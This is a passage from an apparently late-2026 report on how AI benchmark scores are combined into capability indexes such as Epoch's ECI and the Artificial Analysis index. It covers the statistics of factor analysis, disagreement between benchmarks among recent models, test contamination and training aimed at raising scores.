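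Ratings based on comparisons with other models can make an average depend on those models again. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index. Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published rating can still change afterwards. A reader who recalculates the index from the current figures may therefore get a slightly different total.

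Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied this part of social choice theory to seven AI benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests within a benchmark disagreed about the order of the models, the more the overall ranking shifted under changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant models. Every reasonable method gives the same order when all the tests agree, but when they disagree, the order depends on the method and small changes can alter it. HPCC's designers chose tests that differed as much as possible, so a total score for HPCC would have been especially sensitive to how it was calculated.

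### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All the methods so far work best when every model has taken every test, which is rare in AI. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. A plain average of the available scores would favour models that had skipped the hardest tests.

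Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It adapts *item response theory*, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D is the test's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises as C passes D.

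If a model has C = 150 and a test has D = 140 and α = 0.1, then α(C − D) = 1 and the model's expected score is 73%. If the test has D = 155 and the same slope, then α(C − D) = −0.5 and the expected score is 38%.

Slopes differ a lot between real tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range.

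Nobody sets C, D or α by hand. A computer program estimates all of them together from the known scores and leaves the missing ones out. Models that have taken several tests provide the links. For example, suppose one model scores 73% on test X and 38% on test Y, both with a slope of 0.1. Running the equation backwards puts Y's difficulty 15 points above X's. If a second model has taken only X and scored 50%, and a third has taken only Y and scored 50%, the third is 15 points more capable than the second, although they have no test in common. (The real calculation relies on many such links, because any one score may be unusually high or low.)

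Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. It reports the average of the plausible values for C and a range that has a 90% probability of containing C.

Leaving out missing results is safe only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may publish only flattering results. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. Other evaluators count missing results as zeros. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to a benchmark in which AI agents try to beat the code from published computer science papers. The paper counts two Gemini 4 Argon runs as failures because Google's service refused them. This is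 reasonable for a user who needs the task done, but the score then reflects the company's refusal policy as well as the model's ability.

The equation doesn't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. Expected scores would stay the same if 50 were added to every C and D, or if every C and D were doubled and every slope halved. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was originally defined by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues' paper uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65.

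The program estimates model scores and test difficulties together, so new results can shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed. Two models with close scores could therefore swap places when a third model's result is added, as A and B did on win rate. The shifts are usually small because the difficulty estimates also depend on hundreds of other results.

### What a gap of ten points means

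On the Artificial Analysis index, a model can gain ten points by scoring ten percentage points higher on every test or 67 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0 alone. Epoch AI describes its own index, ECI, as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that a score means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. When ECI launched, for example, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points would mean a horizon about four times as long.

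Under the equation, a ten-point increase in the combined score multiplies the odds on each test by e^(10α), where the odds are the expected test score divided by its shortfall from 100%. This factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, so even if the equation is exactly right, the effect of ten points on test results depends on the test.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but Lewis contends that nothing comparable holds for ECI, because the spacing between models comes from the curve Epoch AI chose, σ, and not from the data. On that curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are all equal. Other curves can fit benchmark results about as well but space these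 steps differently. The last step is a fifth shorter than the first on the cumulative bell curve, and a fifth longer on a lopsided curve called the log-log.

Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a different curve would change individual gaps but not the broad picture. The more serious problem is that ECI assumes every test's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and one could stretch or squeeze any part of the scale.

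This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. But evaluators also introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around then, and Lewis calculates that tests released since have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The new tests may have measured the skills the new models were best at, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and real progress in reasoning would have produced a similar pattern.

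Lewis's last objection would apply even to a scale with equal steps, because the scale would measure how readily a model answers test questions, and the model's ability at the underlying work might not improve at the same rate. Similarly, HPL has equal units, but El Capitan's large lead over Fugaku nearly disappears on sparse problems.

The same difficulty arises between ECI and the time horizon. If ten points of ECI always multiply the horizon by four, equal steps cannot represent equal gains in capability on both measures. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every minute counts the same, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. Few people would accept this, which is a reason to prefer ECI's spacing or the logarithm of the horizon, but it does not prove that either is right.

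Epoch AI's claim of linearity therefore depends on its equation, and the test results alone cannot confirm it. A ten-point gap is still good evidence that one model is better than another across the tests. The safest way to describe the size of the gap is to convert it back into expected scores, such as 39% and 59% on WeirdML, which anyone can check against actual results. Saying that a ten-point gain in one year represents as much progress as a ten-point gain in another requires the assumption that Lewis disputes.

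### What the totals hide

Models with the same total can be quite different. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and a scientific coding test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Fable 5.1 also cost $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A buyer would want to know about these differences in performance and cost, which the index score doesn't show.

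Weaker models can have even more uneven results. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, but in Raschka's breakdown it scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 31.7 on general questions, 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science. Someone choosing a model for office work by its total could easily pass it over for one that scores 30 in every category. The index mainly tests English text, so it gives little guidance on other languages, and it doesn't test speech.

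Epoch AI warns that ECI, too, may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and they looked for results that their equation predicted badly. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Gemini models did better. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of these differences. The size of such differences across all models depends on whether one dimension fits the data.

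The spending limit can also change the ranking. Mang and colleagues recalculated FrontierCS 2's own capability index for different spending limits per run. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the highest limits and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the lowest, although DeepSeek's lead depends on how one prices its output.

A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest ECI scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

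One remedy is to publish several totals for different users, which resembles Dongarra's proposal for HPCC. Artificial Analysis has separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that field's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to agents' knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six indexes of an earlier edition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Below the top tier, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.AI changed places from one field to another, so the choice of weights mattered to anyone considering a cheaper model.

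## Whether AI test scores reflect one general capability

The weights an index gives its tests matter only to the extent that the tests disagree. Researchers have mostly found a lot of agreement between AI tests. But much of that agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages, and it looks far weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

### How often two tests agree

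Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using the models scored on both benchmarks in each pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.73 rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time. Correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 correspond to about 80% and 75%. Chance alone would give 50%, and HPL and HPCG gave the same order for 84% of the pairs among the ten supercomputers compared earlier. So a mathematics test predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as on another mathematics test.

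Some of the 17 benchmarks had only five models in common, too few for a precise correlation. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index, ECI, and the individual benchmarks. This is weaker support for a single score than it seems, because ECI is calculated from those benchmarks. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from ECI.

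### Components and factors

*Principal component analysis* is a statistical method for finding patterns across many tests. The first component is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If a few components account for nearly all the variation, a few numbers per model can replace the whole table of scores with little loss.

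The size of the first component depends on how strongly the tests correlate. In the simple case where there are p tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the total variation is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If twelve tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component of their standardized scores explains 1/12 of the variance, or 8%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 54%, and at a correlation of 0.8 it explains 82%.

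*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. In its simplest form, each model has one hidden quantity, the factor, and its score on test j is

scoreⱼ = λⱼ × factor + uniqueⱼ.

The *loading*, λⱼ, measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the last term covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The program estimates the loadings from the correlations and adds factors if one does not fit well enough. Factor analysis models only the variation that tests share, called the *common variance*, whereas principal component analysis also includes the variation unique to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

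A *general factor* is a single variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. Factor analysis can show that such a factor exists, but it cannot identify what the factor is. A factor analysis of supercomputer tests would probably find a strong general factor too, and it would mostly be machine size.

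### One large component and a small Claude component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The tests that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that is high on this component does well on most of the tests.

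The second component was much smaller than the first. It had large positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights for video, visual puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Statisticians use *parallel analysis* to judge whether such a component is real. They generate tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and see how large the components are by chance. Epoch AI's first component easily passed this check, the second was borderline, and the others looked like noise. Many results were missing, however, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models, which may make the models' strengths look more alike than they are.

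Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything.

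Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the deep world, though, a high index score would be good evidence of how a model will do on a kind of work that no benchmark covers, while in the contingent world it would be evidence only about work that developers have specifically trained for.

Epoch AI took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other multi-step work and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, since they would have less reason to buy it if one ability governed everything. But training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others, so this spending is not conclusive. A direct test would be to give models an unusual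 task absent from their training data and see whether the results follow the general component. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because they don't know what the training data contain.

Later scores suggest that the Claude pattern was temporary, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic may have worked on the weakness directly, as the contingent explanation implies, or the models' general ability may have risen enough to make up for it.

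### A larger and cleaner set of scores

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) avoided missing results by using only the 96 configurations on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve selected tests as of 6 July 2026. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis had run every test itself under the same conditions. Four of the tests were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of customer-service agents. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

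All the tests agreed to some extent. The rank correlation between two tests averaged 0.79, and the economic tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Parallel analysis, which compares each component with a threshold from random data, supported only one factor. The first component had 9.53 times the variation of a single test, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had 0.91 times, below its threshold of 1.57.

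Zhu then fitted three factors to see how far the first dominated the others, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. (Parallel analysis supports only one factor, but a single factor would account for 100% by definition.) This is strong evidence that one number captures most of the differences among these 96 configurations. It does not show that the number measures general ability, because newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date accounted for half of the variation in scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505).

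Zhu estimated how fast scores on each test rose over time and subtracted that trend to remove the effect of release date. For example, if scores on a test rise by two points a month, a model released six months later than average is expected to score 12 points above average. If it scores 15 points above average, its adjusted score is three points above average. After this adjustment, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

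The estimated fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so date may make no difference to the share. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported that the prediction failed. The threshold matters little, because Zhu acknowledges basing it on a misreading of an earlier study. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

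Parallel analysis still supported one factor after the adjustment for the time trend, so models of the same age also differ in something general. The adjustment also removes too much if the aim is to isolate ability. Newer models score higher partly because they are more capable, and subtracting the trend removes that improvement too.

### Predicting a test from the others

Zhu also left out one of the economic tests and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven, using only models that had not been used to fit the prediction formula. Predicting a left-out test is closer to how people use an index, since a buyer usually wants to know how a model will do on something the index does not include.

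| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 |
| Average score on the other eleven tests | 0.771 |
| Three factors calculated from the other eleven tests | 0.808 |

A plain average explains 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead explains about a sixth of the rest. This improvement is small but probably not due to chance, because its 95% interval excludes zero. Zhu found a similar average improvement for the eight other tests, so it isn't specific to economic work.

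The result depends on the prediction method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the weights small. A similar linear method showed almost the same improvement from using the three factors. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic tests worse than the average did. Those methods were less accurate overall, and trees often do poorly with fewer than a hundred examples, so the linear results are more credible. Still, Zhu's plan had not specified which method would decide the question, and a gain that becomes a loss under other methods is weak grounds for replacing one score with three.

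Because the average has an R² of 0.771, two models with the same average would still differ on the hidden test by nearly half as much as two models picked at random. The average is good for telling a weak model from a strong one, but when two models have similar averages, the prediction error can easily be larger than the difference between them.

The prediction was also somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because when Zhu hid one economic test, the other three stayed among the eleven tests used to make the prediction. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would better show how well an index built from academic tests predicts paid work.

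### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Other studies have found between one and eight factors. Zhu describes an Oxford master's thesis in which Ryan Kearns found a single factor in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely available models. The factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated with model size. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release date instead of size because developers of the leading models mostly keep the size of their models secret.

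Zhu also reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. With more tests, narrower abilities can appear as separate factors. For example, a mathematics factor can appear in a set with five mathematics tests but not in a set with only one, because any variation specific to mathematics is then counted as unique to that test.

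The number of factors found also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues partly relied on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that accounts for more variation than a single test. The average component accounts for as much variation as a single test, so some components always pass, even in a table of random numbers. Parallel analysis is stricter because it allows for this. On Zhu's data both rules gave one factor, but a third rule, which weighs improvement in fit against the number of factors added, gave four.

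An extended version of ECI from late summer 2026 also has four scales, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, multi-step work and older question-answering tests. It was motivated by the fact that people and models find different tests hard. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can represent both patterns. The extended index predicts hidden scores much better than a version with one scale.

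But the four scales are less certain than that success suggests. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new version of a model probably improves on the last. The fourth scale may also reflect a model's age as much as its ability, because nobody has run the tests that define it on the latest models.

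Although the studies count different numbers of dimensions, nearly all find that test scores correlate positively and that one dimension accounts for more of the variation than any other. The number of smaller dimensions worth naming depends on the tests, the models and the rule for deciding when to stop adding dimensions. One number is a reasonable summary of a table that covers several years of models, but it may not be a good summary of the latest ones.

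### Why models of the same age are harder to rank

Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates affects its correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, so more of its comparisons are close.

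A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and an independent part peculiar to the test. If G is the standard deviation of general ability among the models (a measure of how spread out it is) and T is that of the peculiar part, the correlation between two such tests is

G² / (G² + T²).

Suppose the test-specific part of each score has a standard deviation, T, of 10 points. Among models from several years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a correlation between tests of 400/500, or 0.8. Among models from a single season, it might have a standard deviation of 5 points, which gives 25/125, or 0.2. The tests measure the same things in both cases, but general ability varies much less among models from a single season, so each test's peculiarities have more influence on the ranking.

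For the same reason, HPL and HPCG agreed less once differences in machine size played a smaller part. The effect matters more for AI models because their users have less reason to compare across the whole range. Few buyers in late 2026 are considering a model from 2023. Most are choosing among a handful of recent models, and high correlations between test scores across several years of models are a poor guide to that choice.

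### Five models from one summer

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has enough scores to check this on recent models. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. All five came out within roughly three months of each other. The table below includes every capability test on which OpenAI lists scores for all five models and no two models tie. Scores are percentages, with ranks in brackets.

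| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office software) | 41.4 (1) | 18.1 (4) | 31.4 (2) | 17.4 (5) | 26.9 (3) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research on a command line) | 64.6 (1) | 22.4 (4) | 52.6 (2) | 21.4 (5) | 30.0 (3) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks on a command line) | 57.9 (1) | 37.3 (5) | 55.8 (2) | 44.5 (4) | 52.6 (3) |
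| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 95.9 (1) | 83.3 (3) | 84.3 (2) | 67.5 (5) | 82.1 (4) |
| ExploitGym (exploiting known software flaws) | 42.4 (1) | 30.3 (3) | 30.4 (2) | 28.4 (4) | 22.0 (5) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.1 (1) | 72.7 (3) | 67.4 (5) | 69.9 (4) | 73.7 (2) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 95.0 (1) | 92.5 (2) | 90.0 (4) | 89.2 (5) | 90.4 (3) |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 63.4 (1) | 60.5 (3) | 58.1 (4) | 60.9 (2) | 56.4 (5) |
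| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (changes to real programs) | 53.3 (3) | 47.5 (5) | 50.9 (4) | 53.5 (1) | 53.4 (2) |

Nine tests make 36 pairs. For each pair, Spearman's ρ with five models is 1 − Σd²/20. For AutomationBench and HealthBench, for example, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ is 0.1. The 36 values range from −0.6 to 1.0, and the median is 0.35, about half of Epoch AI's 0.73. Two of these tests agree on which of two models ranks higher 65% of the time.

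Most of that agreement comes from Astra, which ranked first on eight of the nine tests. Among the other four models, the median correlation between tests is 0, and two tests agree on the order of two models 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. None of these four models beat another on more than six of the nine tests. Fable 5.1 scored lower than its predecessor, Fable 5, on DeepSWE, HealthBench and FrontierCode.

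Some of the disagreement is noise. The top three models on FrontierCode were within 0.2 points of each other, and Fable 5.1 beat Sol on ExploitGym by 0.1. Running those tests again could easily reverse the order. Other differences are much too large to be noise. Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high as Sol on Terminal-Bench Science, but Sol beat it by more than five points on DeepSWE.

AutomationBench and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which all require a model to carry out a series of steps on a computer, correlate with each other at 0.9 or 1.0. When Zhu fitted three factors after adjusting for date, one consisted mainly of tests of this kind. An ability to do multi-step work may explain both results. But DeepSWE and FrontierCode, which also involve multi-step work, correlate with these three tests at 0.4 or less, so it is unclear which tasks such an ability would cover.

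The comparison covers only five models, and OpenAI chose both the models and the tests to introduce a product. It used the best result from any effort setting. Anthropic's models were tested on BenchCAD with three modifications, and when Fable 5.1 refused a HealthBench question, Opus 5 answered it instead. A different selection could change the order at the top. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the same page lists as it stood before the September revisions, Astra was fourth of the five, behind all three Claude models. The low agreement among the other four is harder to attribute to OpenAI's choices, since the company had little to gain from making its competitors' order inconsistent.

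Surge AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, designed a test of reading professional charts that shows a similar split. Its *DAYJOB* page lists Astra at 71% and Fable 5.1 at 46.2%, although the two models tied at 53 on the September version of the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%, which suggests that the weakness was specific to Fable 5.1 and not shared by the whole Claude family.

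### The November models and the Remote Labor Index

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, together with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one or the other led on 13 of 15 lines of results in Anthropic's comparison with rival models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own table had shown Astra ahead on nearly everything. Within each table, the tests appear to agree about which model is best, but the two tables have different models ahead.

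The two coding tests for which Franzen reports scores from three developers' models rank those models in the same order. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On FrontierSWE v2, they scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%, respectively. On AutomationBench, however, Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. If Astra's 41.4% from September is comparable, the rank correlation between AutomationBench and either coding test is −0.5. With only three models, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so this adds little beyond showing that the order can change.

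Effort settings complicate even these comparisons. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 ran at the Xhigh setting and Carbon at Medium. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports that at the lower High setting Fable 5.2 scored 45.3%, just below Opus 5.5's best result of 45.5%. Which of the two Anthropic models ranks higher on this test therefore depends on how much computing time a user will pay for.

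The largest gap is on the Remote Labor Index, which is a single benchmark despite its name. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra.

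Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 but scored only 8% higher on FrontierCode 2.0, even at its best setting. As with El Capitan and Fugaku, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

A single capability could still produce both results, because ECI allows some tests to be steeper than others. But the Remote Labor Index would have to be nearly seven times as steep as FrontierCode 2.0 to account for Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on both tests, and about four times as steep to account for its lead over Astra. In Epoch AI's own example of two tests with very different slopes, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the ratio is 2.6. It seems more likely that Fable 5.2 improved especially at long, unsupervised projects. Vonk reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, so the score more than doubled in two months.

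The software around a model also affects this score. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, but these models also had better tools and instructions than earlier ones. Vonk notes that Anthropic itself measured every figure in the November table. If Anthropic's setup suited Fable 5.2 better than it suited Astra, the setup would account for some of the gap between them. That is a less convincing explanation for the equally large gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, since Anthropic makes both.

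## What happens when AI developers aim at the score

A supercomputer centre that wants a higher TOP500 rank can buy a machine suited to HPL, as Blue Waters' managers could have done. Because HPL rejects any answer with too large an error, a higher score still means that the machine solved a dense system of linear equations faster, but the machine may not be faster at other work.

AI evaluators check answers too, but a correct answer proves less. Programmers fixed the bugs in a coding benchmark years ago, so the bugs matter only as a sample of those users will bring. A model that has memorised a fix passes the check but may still fail on another bug of the same kind. An AI score can therefore rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, even if the developer isn't trying to cheat.

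### Leaked answers and faulty tests

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the internet, so a public benchmark can easily end up in it by accident.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI coding, was especially exposed. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. Tests that the model can't see then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken. The original fixes and discussions of them are public.

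OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 all reproduced the original fix or details of the task description word for word on some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce the new code and its exact line numbers.

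OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of these. For example, one task fails any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions. Another 26 tasks had tests for features that the instructions left out.

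Faulty tests make contamination worse. When tests require a specific name that the instructions don't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included roughly when the project had introduced an unmentioned parameter that the tests required. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

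The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to each model's score, or whether it changed their order. OpenAI also had a motive to retire a test that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, according to METR (2026). But OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised answers, and outside reviewers have similar concerns. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high. In its own runs, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix during the test, but these precautions can't remove what the model learned in training.

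OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. In 9.4% of all tasks, they judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete work pass. By their count, about a quarter of the benchmark had other faults, most of which should make correct work fail. Yet the best model passed 80% of the benchmark, so it must have passed at least a fifth of those tasks. It may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. OpenAI found some contamination in Pro, though it was less frequent and less severe than in Verified.

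Tests can also accept work that a human reviewer would reject. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap still matters for rankings because GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that the automated tests don't measure.

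There are few recent estimates of how common contamination is. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. Reddy estimated that this raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were already old by then. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects earlier estimates, which range from 16% of MMLU for Llama 2 to more than 90% of some benchmarks for GPT-3. The share of contaminated questions doesn't reliably show how much scores were affected, because a model may have seen a question without learning the answer.

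### Training on similar tasks

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train on close imitations. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that this has effects similar to memorisation. But models also acquire skills through practice, and a model trained on thousands of bug fixes may really be better at fixing bugs. One way to tell the difference is to see whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

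In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of data from Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the style of Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

In its reply to the study, Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would respond the same way. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena itself, though this may not hold for a model trained specifically for this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that training can raise a score on one test without much general improvement, but weaker evidence about how much such training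 affects Arena's public ranking.

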